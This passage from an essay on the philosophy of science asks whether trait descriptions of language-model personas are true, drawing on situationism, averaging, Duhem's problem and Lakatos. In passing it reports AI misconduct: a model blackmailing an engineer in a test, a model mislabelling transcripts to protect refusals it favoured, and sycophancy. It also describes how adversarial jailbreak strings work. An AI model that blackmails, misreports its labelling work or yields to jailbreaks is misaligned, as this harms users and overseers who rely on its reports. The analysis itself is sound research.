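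This resembles form (c) of the argument against personas, in which a false consequence refutes a description, except that it concerns a whole population. Doris's summary was that "people typically lack character", though he admitted this was a crude way to put it. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, he distinguishes *stability*, behaving the same way whenever a similar situation recurs, from *consistency*, behaving the same way across very different situations. He accepts a version of stability but rejects consistency. He thinks people have *local traits*, such as being helpful after finding a dime.

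Harman at first went further and suggested that there might be no such thing as character. By 2009, in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, he had settled on the weaker claim that social psychology should make us less confident that character traits obviously exist, though it does not demonstrate that they don't. This is closer to form (a), which removes a reason for a belief without refuting it.

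Defenders of virtue ethics most often reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. A persona realist can't use this reply as easily, because "agreeable" and "cautious" are meant to describe ordinary chatbots.

### Averaging over many acts

The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that single acts are too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait. For example, a talkative boy may be quiet at lunch because he is tired. If we average over many occasions, such chance effects tend to cancel out.

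The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If single acts correlate with one another at *r*, an average over *k* acts correlates with an average over *k* other acts at

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

This is the formula for standardised alpha again, with acts in place of questionnaire statements. For r = 0.1 and k = 20,

r₂₀ = (20 × 0.1) / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 2 / 2.9 ≈ 0.69

People's scores on one act predict which of two people will score higher on another act about 53% of the time. Their averages over twenty acts predict which of them will have the higher average over twenty other acts about 74% of the time. Newcomb's result also looks less discouraging when calculated this way. With r = 0.14, the boys' averages over his 21 situations should correlate at about 0.77 with their averages over 21 other situations of the same kind.

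Averaging helps questionnaires too. Suppose a trait score correlates at only 0.2 with any one act, and the acts correlate with one another at 0.1. The correlation between the score and an average over *k* acts is then

0.2 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.1))

which comes to about 0.53 for twenty acts.

Doris accepts that averages can reveal broad trends, but replies that they do not justify much confidence about what someone will do on a particular occasion. He quotes Epstein's own admission that such predictions are "usually hopeless". Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but someone who studied only such averages would give up on forecasting the weather. A developer who wants to know whether a model will blackmail an engineer in one unusual situation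 also needs a prediction about a particular occasion.

### Why twenty runs of one prompt are not twenty acts

The formula assumes that every act reflects the trait equally well and that the other influences on one act are unrelated to those on the next. The acts we want to predict must also come from the same range of situations as those we observed. Repeated runs of one prompt violate the assumption of unrelated influences because they all share that prompt's peculiarities.

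Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the variance in behaviour between models comes from their general level of a trait, 60% from each model's own stable reactions to particular situations, and 30% from random noise. A single act in one situation then correlates at 0.1 with a single act in another, as in the calculation above.

| Acts observed | Acts predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One run in each of 20 situations | One run in each of 20 new situations | 0.69 |
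| 20 runs of one prompt | 20 more runs of the same prompt | 0.98 |
| 20 runs of one prompt | 20 runs of a prompt about a different situation | 0.14 |

Even a million runs per prompt would leave the last figure at 0.14, because repetition removes the noise but not the reaction to that particular situation. The 0.98 mostly measures something like one of Doris's local traits, though a researcher who saw only that figure might think they had measured agreeableness very precisely.

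Testing a model with reworded prompts gives only limited evidence of how it will behave in other situations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) distinguishes *test-retest reliability*, or stability when researchers repeat the same test, from *parallel-forms reliability*, or consistency across prompts with the same meaning. A model could do well on both and still behave differently in a new situation. Twenty acts relevant to agreeableness would have to come from situations as different as haggling over a price and commenting on a bad poem.

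### Stable patterns in the variation

Averaging treats the differences between a person's acts as noise. Mischel and Shoda tested this assumption using observations of children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp. Over six weeks, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded what the child did in five kinds of situation: when another child teased or provoked them, or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult warned, punished or praised them.

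For each situation, the researchers calculated how far a child was above or below the group's average, which gave each child a profile across situations. They made two profiles per child from separate sets of occasions and correlated them. If each child had only a general level of each behaviour plus noise, these correlations should average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk.

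One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. A second child was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way and not particularly aggressive when warned. "If an adult warns him, he lashes out" describes the first child better than "aggressive" does. The children's behaviour varied somewhat predictably with the situation, a pattern researchers have also looked for in models. The correlations for whining and friendly talk are low, though, so those profiles must contain a lot of noise.

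If-then profiles are a good defence of stable personality but a weaker defence of broad traits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theory behind them is compatible with people having only local traits, so Doris could accept much of it.

If-then profiles also help explain why people believe they are consistent. In a study of 63 college students, those who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But their if-then profiles had an average stability correlation of nearly 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost no stability. Their self-reports, which had looked wrong, matched this different kind of consistency. The same may not be true of language models, but researchers could check before concluding that a model's self-description is false.

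In 2001, William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states, measured by having people report several times a day how they are acting at that moment. A typical person shows nearly every level of extraversion within a few weeks, but their average is very stable. Calling someone extraverted then means that they act outgoing more often than others do, so a quiet evening does not contradict it. An equivalent description of an agreeable model would predict how often it gives in across a range of situations.

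### Life outcomes

Traits also help predict how people's lives go. The encyclopedia cites several reviews, including one by Roberts and colleagues from 2007, as evidence that Big Five ratings predict how people think and behave and the consequences. For example, conscientious people tend to avoid risky behaviour and do better at work, while neurotic people are more often dissatisfied with their jobs. Success at work depends on thousands of separate acts, so by Epstein's reasoning, traits should predict it better than they predict any one of those acts.

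These results support the claim that people have stable trait profiles, but they don't establish the stronger realist claim that something inside a person corresponds to each trait. According to the encyclopedia, most leading Big Five researchers regard the five traits as convenient labels for how people tend to be, not as causes of what they do, even though the traits predict behaviour. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa are among the few who consider them causes.

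### Why models need their own evidence

Epstein's reply works only because people's acts in different situations do correlate a little. If *r* were zero, averaging over a thousand acts would still give a correlation of zero. We can't infer from the human data that *r* is above zero for a given trait in language models. Lin similarly argues that a questionnaire scale that is valid for people isn't valid for a model just because the model can give plausible answers to it. Zhao and colleagues come closest to providing the necessary evidence. They found tendencies that carried over between tasks in 80 models, but these concerned working style more than character.

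Many model studies compare only about a dozen systems, too few to estimate a correlation precisely, whereas *r* in human research usually describes differences between many people. If a study of twelve models finds a correlation of 0.3 between a trait and a behaviour, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.75. With 1,000 people, it would run from 0.24 to 0.36. If several of the models come from one company and share training data, they are not independent cases, and the interval for the twelve models should be even wider.

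Some researchers, including Han and colleagues, instead study variation between runs of a single model. This is like asking whether a person takes more risks on days when they feel more extraverted. Mischel's correlation of 0.3 describes differences between people, so it is not the right benchmark for these results.

Zhang and colleagues adapt a framework from the psychologist David Funder, in which persons, situations and behaviour each help explain the other two. But they treat a set of features inside one model as the person, so their results can't show whether models that differ in those features differ in their everyday behaviour.

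Researchers could get a larger population by giving one model hundreds of personas and comparing them. This would test whether a character's description predicts how the model behaves when playing that character. Researchers would learn much less about the Assistant, the character most users want to predict.

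## Which assumption is at fault when a trait prediction fails

If a model whose persona is described as agreeable refuses to give way, the description may be false. But the prediction that the model would give way also relied on other assumptions, and one of those may be false instead. Form (c) of the argument against personas, in which a false consequence refutes a description, works only if we can rule that out.

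### Predictions come in bundles

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. In one of his examples, Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied the opposite, but only with further assumptions about how water acts on the particles. The experiment showed that the theory or at least one of these assumptions was false, but not which.

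*Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) argues that this is a problem for logic more than for working scientists. Scientists usually know more about some of their assumptions than about others, and this can justify suspecting one in particular.

The prediction that Han and colleagues tested, that a model which scores high on agreeableness will give way to users, has at least five premises:

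1. The model has the trait when it plays this persona.
2. The questionnaire measures the trait.
3. Agreeableness leads to giving way in models, as it tends to in people.
4. The same persona is active during the questionnaire and during the task.
5. The model is able to act as the persona would.

Premise 1 is the trait claim, and the other four are auxiliary assumptions. Premise 5 is fairly safe in this case, because chat models plainly can change their answers when a user objects. Premise 3 is less certain, since Shah and colleagues found the human pattern in only 9 of 13 small models.

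### How Newton's theory survived a failed prediction

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, used probabilities to work out which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. His main example concerns the moon, which appears to speed up very slowly in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too weak to matter.

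Dorling guessed that a typical astronomer of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. On his figures, the failed prediction lowers the theory's probability only to about 0.897, but lowers the auxiliary assumption's to about 0.003.

Newton's theory kept most of its probability because its rivals could hardly explain the moon's motion either. Dorling assumed that theories able to produce such an effect had only 2% of the rivals' total probability, so giving up Newton's theory would not have helped much. This result did not depend on the theory being more probable to begin with. When Dorling swapped the starting figures, the theory fell only from 0.6 to 0.56, while the auxiliary assumption fell from 0.9 to 0.067.

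Dorling thought that the social sciences are usually different. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories would have predicted, so Marx's theory deserved much of the blame. Persona descriptions are more like Marx's theory than Newton's, because when a model described as agreeable refuses to give way, an obvious explanation is that it isn't agreeable.

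### The calculation for an agreeable persona

Suppose, with invented figures, that the trait claim has a 70% chance of being true, the auxiliary assumptions have a 40% chance of all being true, and the two are independent. The second figure can be this low even when each assumption is likely, since four independent assumptions that are each 80% likely have only a 41% chance of all being true. Suppose also that the prediction fails 5% of the time if the trait claim and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, and 50% of the time otherwise.

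The probability that everything is true is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the overall probability of failure is

0.28 × 0.05 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.374

There is a 0.42 chance that the model has the trait but an auxiliary is false, and a 0.12 chance that the auxiliaries are true but the model lacks the trait. After a failure, the probabilities are therefore

trait claim: (0.28 × 0.05 + 0.42 × 0.5) / 0.374 ≈ 0.60

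auxiliaries: (0.28 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.5) / 0.374 ≈ 0.20

The probability of the trait claim falls by about a seventh, and that of the auxiliaries, which was already low, falls by half. In general, if *a* is the starting probability of the auxiliaries, a failure multiplies the odds of the trait claim by 1 − 0.9*a*, so it counts more against the trait claim when the auxiliaries are better supported.

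| Trait claim before | Auxiliaries before | Trait claim after | Auxiliaries after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

A trait claim that starts at 0.7 falls below 0.5 only if the auxiliary assumptions started above about 0.63. The last row uses Dorling's starting probabilities for the Newton case. The trait claim falls to 0.81, much further than Newton's theory did, because here a model without the trait would often fail the test.

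How often a model without the trait would fail depends on the test. Take the prediction that an agreeable model will not insult a user who has just thanked it. Almost no chat model would do that, agreeable or not. If a model without the trait would fail only 10% of the time when the auxiliaries are true, a failure barely changes the probability of the trait claim (0.69) but lowers that of the auxiliaries to 0.08. After such an insult, it makes sense to look for something odd in the set-up, such as a hostile instruction earlier in the conversation. If a model without the trait would instead fail 90% of the time, the probability of the trait claim falls to 0.53. A failure therefore counts more against the trait claim when the test separates agreeable models from others.

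The assumption of independence is doubtful for personas. A high questionnaire score is often our main reason for believing the trait claim, so if the questionnaire is bad, we should also believe the trait claim less. Suppose the trait claim is 90% likely if the auxiliaries are true and about 57% likely if they are not, so that its overall probability is still 70%. A failed prediction then lowers it to 56% instead of 60%. A persona realist who blames the questionnaire therefore also has to give up some of the evidence for the trait.

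Repeating a test does little to show which assumption is at fault if the same auxiliary assumptions are in doubt each time. With the original figures, the probability of the trait claim never falls below 0.58, however many times the prediction fails. We become certain that the trait claim or an auxiliary is false, but we don't learn which. Five failures in tests with independent auxiliaries would lower the trait claim's probability to 0.20.

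### Strevens's formula and the objections to it

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a simpler way to divide the blame. He treated the failure as showing only that the theory and the auxiliaries are not both true. If *t* and *a* are their starting probabilities and they are independent, the theory's new probability is

t(1 − a) / (1 − ta)

For *t* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.4, this gives 0.58 for the trait claim and 0.17 for the auxiliaries. The figure for the trait claim is the same as after endless repetitions of one test. The formula is convenient because we don't have to estimate how often a model without the trait would fail.

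Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks, and the persona example supports them. Strevens's formula gives 0.58 whether the model refused to give way or insulted someone who had thanked it, while the fuller calculation gave values from 0.53 to 0.69 depending on the test. Strevens meant to capture only the effect the evidence has by refuting the bundle, but for personas the rest of its effect is often too large to ignore.

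A more basic complaint is that anyone can get the answer they want by choosing suitable prior probabilities. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, is a prominent critic of the whole approach. Hartmann (2024) defends Bayesian methods in general but doubts that this use of them would have impressed the philosopher Imre Lakatos. According to Hartmann, Mayo called it "Dorling's Homework Problem". As in a homework problem, the probabilities are given at the start. A persona realist could give the auxiliary assumptions a prior probability of 0.2, a sceptic could give them 0.9, and both could calculate correctly. They would need evidence about the auxiliary assumptions themselves to settle their disagreement.

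### Experiments that isolate one premise

Repeating one test can't settle whether a model has a trait, so researchers should vary every other assumption behind the prediction. They could measure agreeableness by questionnaire, by observers' ratings and by the model's internal activity, then use each measure to predict a different kind of behavior in a different setting. If nearly all the predictions fail, the trait claim is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because it is the only one they share.

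To test the questionnaire, researchers could train copies of a model to act more or less agreeably in many kinds of conversation, without training them to describe themselves, and then give every copy the questionnaire. If the copies behave very differently but score similarly, the questionnaire is at fault. Weckauff and colleagues did something similar for harmfulness, and some of their most harmful models described themselves as aligned. A clear result for agreeableness would be more useful than another demonstration that scores change with wording.

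**The link from trait to act.** To test whether the human link between agreeableness and giving way holds in a model, researchers can raise its agreeableness without mentioning giving way, for example by steering, and check that other agreeable conduct also increases, such as tactful criticism and cooperation in games. If all of this increases but the model gives way no more often than before, the link has failed and the trait claim can stand. This would not be very surprising, because developers who train a model to be pleasant may also train it specifically not to cave in. The model could then be agreeable without giving way, which is rare in people.

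The act itself may also be ambiguous. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest testing this by watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. For language models, they likewise recommend changing the prompt slightly so that the competing explanations predict different behaviour.

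Smith and colleagues also show that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be honest. Similarly, a model that switches sides after a user disagrees may be deferring to the user or may have been persuaded, which would be quite reasonable in the moral dilemmas that Han and colleagues used. Agreeableness was supposed to predict only deference. To tell the two apart, researchers could have the model answer the question again for a third person who has expressed no opinion. If it goes back to its original answer, it was probably deferring.

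**The active persona.** An instruction to play a character may have no effect, or may wear off before the task begins. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a useful check, in which a classifier is trained to recognise which of 43 personas wrote a text. On a pool of 145,090 posts and comments by agents running on different models, the classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing. When it was trained and tested on one model's texts at a time, its accuracy was 50.8% for Gemma, 42.7% for Magistral, and lowest for Qwen.

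These agents were therefore not ignoring their personas. But a classifier might recognise a persona by its favourite subjects even if its traits are not active. To test premise 4, researchers would have to train the classifier on text from the questionnaire session and apply it to text from the task. They should also leave out the sentence in which the model gives in or refuses, or they would be using the failed prediction as evidence about the persona.

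Another possibility is that the assigned persona and the Assistant are both active. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the internal activity of a Gemma model when it answered as the Assistant, played a role in a chat and wrote a character in a story. Features for the Assistant's traits and identity stayed active during role-play but were absent when the model wrote story characters. The contrast was even clearer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If this holds generally, a model asked to play an agreeable person is still partly the Assistant, which may have been trained to keep its position when challenged.

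Researchers could easily test this by putting the same agreeable character through the same argument twice, once in role-play and once in a third-person story the model writes. If the character gives in only in the story, the model can portray the trait, and the Assistant's influence probably caused the failure in role-play.

The Assistant would still have some influence on the story version of the test. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide the task. Heads meant calculating the odds of a dice roll, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words. The model without post-training showed no such preference, so researchers should run the story test on it as well.

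A trait prediction assumes that the model can display the trait, but a low score may mean either that it can't or that it normally doesn't. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a model's expression of a persona as the average score of its replies under a particular system prompt, and notes that this score can be low under the default prompt but high under one that asks for the persona. Prompting the model to display the trait therefore tests whether it can. If it gives way to contradiction when told to, inability can't explain why it held firm under the agreeable persona.

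Persona prompts apparently change what a model is willing to do more easily than what it knows. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that telling a model to be an expert lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 71.6% to at best 68.0%, although one would expect an expert to do better. The study suggests that the prompt makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. It also reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona made models refuse more attacks on every benchmark, by as much as 17.7% on one of them. The failed prediction about accuracy is therefore evidence that the model plays an expert poorly, but only weak evidence that it wasn't playing one.

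### Blaming the author instead of the character

Marks and colleagues rely on the ability premise to defend the persona selection model. They discuss behaviours that look unlike those of any human character. Models good at advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, miscounted the R's in "strawberry" and given bizarre answers to altered versions of famous riddles. They think that in each case the network was trying to portray a competent Assistant and did it badly.

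Marks and colleagues explain this with a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right number, or may have chosen the number for reasons unrelated to the character, for instance to send readers a coded message. Only the third explanation would count against the persona selection model, because the number would then not be part of portraying a character. Marks and colleagues think that typical model mistakes are of the first two kinds.

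This explanation is convincing for "strawberry", because the network probably hasn't learned how many R's the word has. But Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8 just after working out the right answer, so ignorance can't explain that failure. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had learned two conflicting things about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the network to an actor whose stage directions contradict each other.

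In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find adversarial strings, mostly gibberish, that make models comply with harmful requests. It's hard to see why gibberish would be evidence that the Assistant is a compliant character. Marks and colleagues reply that the strings exploit a bug in the network, much as someone could change a story by getting its author drunk. The search looked for strings that make the model begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". After that opening, a compliant character is the most plausible one to finish the reply.

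### Lakatos's test for excuses

Each of these explanations saves the theory by blaming something else, which is not wrong in itself. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers blamed an unknown planet instead of Newton's theory, and then found Neptune where the calculations had placed it. Lakatos used cases like this to distinguish good defences from bad ones. He described a research programme as a *hard core* of central claims surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses that scientists may change to protect the core. A change is *progressive* if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true. If it only accommodates what people already knew, the programme is *degenerating*.

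The hard core of the persona selection model is the claim that the network portrays characters. Explaining a failed prediction as a mistake by the network, the characters' author, keeps that claim and changes an auxiliary assumption. The change can be progressive if it predicts which mistakes will occur. If the network can't count letters, every character it plays should miscount them, including a professional proofreader. If the proofreader counts correctly, the network has the ability, and the Assistant's mistake needs another explanation.

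The mistake of calling 9.11 larger than 9.9 needs a more specific hypothesis, because these networks can handle decimals. One possibility is that the network treats the numbers as software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. If so, models should make the mistake more often in conversations about software and less often when the numbers are lengths in metres.

The explanation of the arithmetic contradiction is also testable. A habit of answering "no" should cause no contradiction when the question is whether 3 + 5 = 9, because "no" is then correct. The habit also shouldn't matter when the question is what 3 + 5 is. If the network treats yes-or-no arithmetic questions as tricks, telling it that there is no trick should reduce the contradictions. The gibberish strings should become much less effective if researchers prevent the reply from opening compliantly. If a model opened with a refusal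 and then complied anyway, that would be evidence against Marks and colleagues' account.

A limited author also makes mistakes regardless of who benefits. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled most transcripts when accurate labels threatened refusals it seemed to approve of, but very few when accurate labels protected them. A model that couldn't read the transcripts would have done badly in both cases. Blaming the author for the wrong labels would therefore be an excuse, and a character with a motive explains them better.

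Even a progressive defence doesn't prove the hard core. Mayo points out that Lakatos conceded scientists can defend *any* hard core progressively. The proofreader's miscounting would show that the network can't count letters, which someone who doesn't believe in personas could accept just as easily. To support the persona selection model in particular, a new prediction has to depend on the character as well as the network's limits. For example, a boastful character and a modest one should miscount the letters equally often but react differently when a user corrects them.

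## Where the comparison with past scientific theories breaks down

The arguments against persona realism are modeled on Laudan's list of successful theories that were later discarded. But descriptions of a chatbot's character differ from the caloric theory in several ways, some of which help realists and some of which help their opponents.

### Few descriptions succeeded before they failed

Every theory on Laudan's list worked for a while, but most of the persona descriptions behind failed trait predictions did badly as soon as someone tested them against behavior. These failures support form (a), which denies that persona descriptions predict well, and form (c), in which a false consequence refutes one description. Form (b) requires descriptions that predicted well and were still false, and the best candidates come from multiple-choice tests.

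In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and those in China above those in the United States. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with two answer scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but on a five-point scale it chose the neutral middle in 100% of comparisons.

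The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o had no preference, since post-training probably encourages models to say that all lives are equal, and a biased person might say so too. Testing whether such preferences affect anything else is more informative. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* did this with seven newer models, whose fitted rankings had predicted their further choices very well. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models then compared the two texts without seeing the offer. The table shows the result beside three checks.

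| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to work hard, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better or worse, but preferring an outcome made no detectable difference to how well they wrote. "Prefers this outcome" therefore predicted the models' choices well without accurately describing what motivates them, which is close to what form (b) requires. The last row is more favorable to realism, because "reluctant to help harmful causes" did predict a change in the work. However, the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

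In an older case, researchers compared models' survey answers with those of different groups of people, and suggested that the best-matching groups might be better represented in the training text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, later put 25 census questions to 43 models and found that the models tended to choose certain answer labels, such as "A". When they shuffled the options and averaged the results, the answers were close to random. This explains the apparent resemblance, because a model that answers at random will look more like a group that splits 52 to 48 on a question than one that splits 90 to 10, whatever its training text contained.

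Political profiles had a similar history. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to pick one of its options. The models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and different ones again when they could answer in their own words.

In all these cases the earlier success was narrow, because the descriptions fitted or predicted only more answers in the same format. That is a much weaker success than predicting Fresnel's bright spot. Some of the original claims were also modest. Serapio-García and colleagues called their personality measurements reliable and valid "under specific prompting configurations", so later findings of different results under other configurations don't contradict them. Form (b) therefore has a few genuine cases, nearly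 all of one type, and realists can fairly say that this is too little evidence for a conclusion about personas in general.

### Each release is a new object

Heat stayed the same when physicists gave up the caloric theory, so the old theory and the new one were about the same thing and could not both be right. But two descriptions of chatbots contradict each other only if they are about the same model, and developers replace their models every few months. They also change models without renaming them, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

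Some findings that appear to overturn earlier ones may not, because the studies tested different models. Serapio-García and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, while Meyer and colleagues, who traced most differences between models' trait scores to response bias, included models from 2026. They could both be right about the models they tested. The GPT-4o case is a stronger example of an overturned finding because Khan and colleagues tested a model of the same name and reproduced the original preference before making it disappear.

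If realists use this defence and treat failed predictions about an old model as weak evidence about a new one, they have to treat successful predictions the same way, and show again with each release that a persona description is credible.

General claims about language models are different, because a new model can refute them. Mazeika and colleagues claimed that models' preferences become more coherent as models grow. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with ladders of seven versions of an outcome, each more desirable than the last. In an invented example, a new drug slightly eases a disease at the bottom of the ladder and cures it at the top. The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers the weak drug to some alternative should also prefer the cure to that alternative, so the share of trials in which the model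 chooses the drug should never fall as the outcomes improve.

GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of comparisons, and in 58.6% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply increase with model size. The standard is strict, since one small dip among the seven win rates counts as a failure, but a model that always or never picks the drug passes automatically. The results suggest that the models' preferences are somewhat coherent, but less so than the earlier work had claimed.

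Response bias has also persisted. Among the 46 open models that Meyer and colleagues tested, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. Researchers keep using the same kind of test on new models, and it keeps having the same fault. An induction about the test can therefore apply to new models much better than an induction about the models' characters.

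### Success that developers manufacture

Nobody could make heat behave more like a fluid to suit the caloric theory, but AI companies routinely write a description of the character they want and then train the model until it fits. If the description later predicts the model's behaviour, the training explains why, so we don't need to invoke a miracle or a deeper truth about the model.

Pizzochero and Ratti made the same point about their cancer-detecting network. Applied to personas, it weakens the no-miracles argument.

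However, the argument is less damaging to personas than to the cancer network, because training a chatbot can give it a trait, whereas training a network cannot give a tissue sample cancer. A dog trained to be calm really is calm. Meyer and colleagues say the only stable tendencies in language models may be those that post-training produced, whether on purpose, like helpfulness, or as a side effect, like sycophancy. If so, manufactured traits would be the realist's best examples.

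It is still uncertain whether training produced a general trait or only the right behaviour in situations like those used in training. Pizzochero and Ratti's work suggests a way to find out. They measured how far each image from a second hospital lay from the ten most similar training images, as the network represents them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. A developer could similarly measure how far a new situation lies from the conversations used in post-training. If "honest" stops predicting the model's behaviour in situations only slightly different from those conversations, the model has probably learned honest-looking habits rather than a general trait.

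Some failures are also more serious because companies deliberately train models to have the traits in question. When a model trained to be harmless blackmails an engineer in a test, realists cannot say that somebody misdescribed an unfamiliar character. They can still say that the training covered too few situations, as Anthropic did about its Claude 4 models, but this concedes that the resulting trait was narrow.

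### Models can be copied and opened

Philosophers look at how earlier scientific theories fared partly because they can't look ahead to see whether physicists will still believe in today's particles in 300 years. A persona description is easier to check directly. Khan and colleagues did this just by adding a neutral option to the answer scale. Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model saw earlier questions, how they read off its answers and the order of the options. In all ten conditions they tested, a questionnaire's apparent reliability fell steeply as its share of reversed items rose.

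When such a check is available, it should count for more than a track record. If nine earlier profiles depended on the answer format, there is reason to suspect the tenth. But if researchers then test the tenth in many formats and it stays the same, the nine failures hardly matter.

Someone with a copy of a model can also record all its internal activity, change any part of it and run the same conversation again. Nineteenth-century physicists had no such access to unobservable things such as electrons. The dispute about personas is over how to describe activity that researchers can already measure, and more measurement may not settle it. Outsiders lack this kind of access to most commercial models, though, and once a company withdraws a model, descriptions of it become as hard to check as any historical claim.

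Both sides can use these advantages, so they favour neither conclusion. They do make a general induction from past failures less necessary.

### One wrong attribution and a narrower induction

The entries on Laudan's list are whole theories, whereas "this model is agreeable" is more like a diagnosis. A doctor who wrongly diagnoses measles has not refuted the theory that viruses cause measles. Likewise, persona realism could be true in general even if many particular descriptions are false. Meyer and colleagues, whose results are among the most damaging to existing trait profiles, warn against concluding that language models have no dispositions.

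A high enough rate of wrong diagnoses would still be a reason to distrust the method behind them. Philosophers distinguish a *global* pessimistic induction, which covers all scientific theories, from *local* ones, which cover a single field or method. Medical research is one example, because later studies have contradicted many of its published findings. Doubts about those studies give us no reason to doubt the existence of atoms. A local induction about personas could run as follows:

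1. Researchers have attributed many traits and values to language models from multiple-choice answers in a single format.
2. When others changed the format, many of these attributions failed.
3. A new attribution made in the same way resembles the old ones in the respects that matter.
4. So, until someone tests it in other formats, we should not put much trust in it.

This argument avoids most of the problems above. It is about a method that stays the same while the models change, and it doesn't require the old attributions to have been impressively successful. It also doesn't assume that a failed attribution is a failure of persona theory.

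The second premise is limited to "many" because nobody seems to have counted, and some results don't fit the pattern. A classifier could recognise nine recent models from their questionnaire profiles, even after a change of language. Schwager and colleagues' evidence against questionnaires came only from small models. They also suggest averaging the answers to the 625 equivalent prompts that their design gives for each persona and statement, which should cancel much of the effect of any one wording. They have not yet tested whether the averages are accurate. If they are, attributions based on them would no longer resemble the old ones, and the third premise would be false of these attributions.

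### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, draws a different lesson from history that may suit personas better. Scientists often list the possible explanations, rule out all but one and accept the one left. This works only if the true explanation was on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of mechanics, where the evidence for Aristotle's theory, then Descartes's, then Newton's also supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived. Kyle Stanford infers that scientists today are probably missing serious alternatives too.

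Darwin is one of his main cases. According to Ruhmkorff's summary in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011), Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused the similar features of their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might cause both.

The case for persona realism also often relies on elimination. The argument is that a chatbot's conduct is too orderly for random text and too human for an alien agent, so it must come from a character. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives the persona account a probability of 50%, its known rivals 30% and accounts nobody has thought of 20%. Evidence then rules out every known rival but fits the persona account and the unknown accounts equally well. The probability of the persona account rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%, and more evidence of the same sort cannot raise it further.

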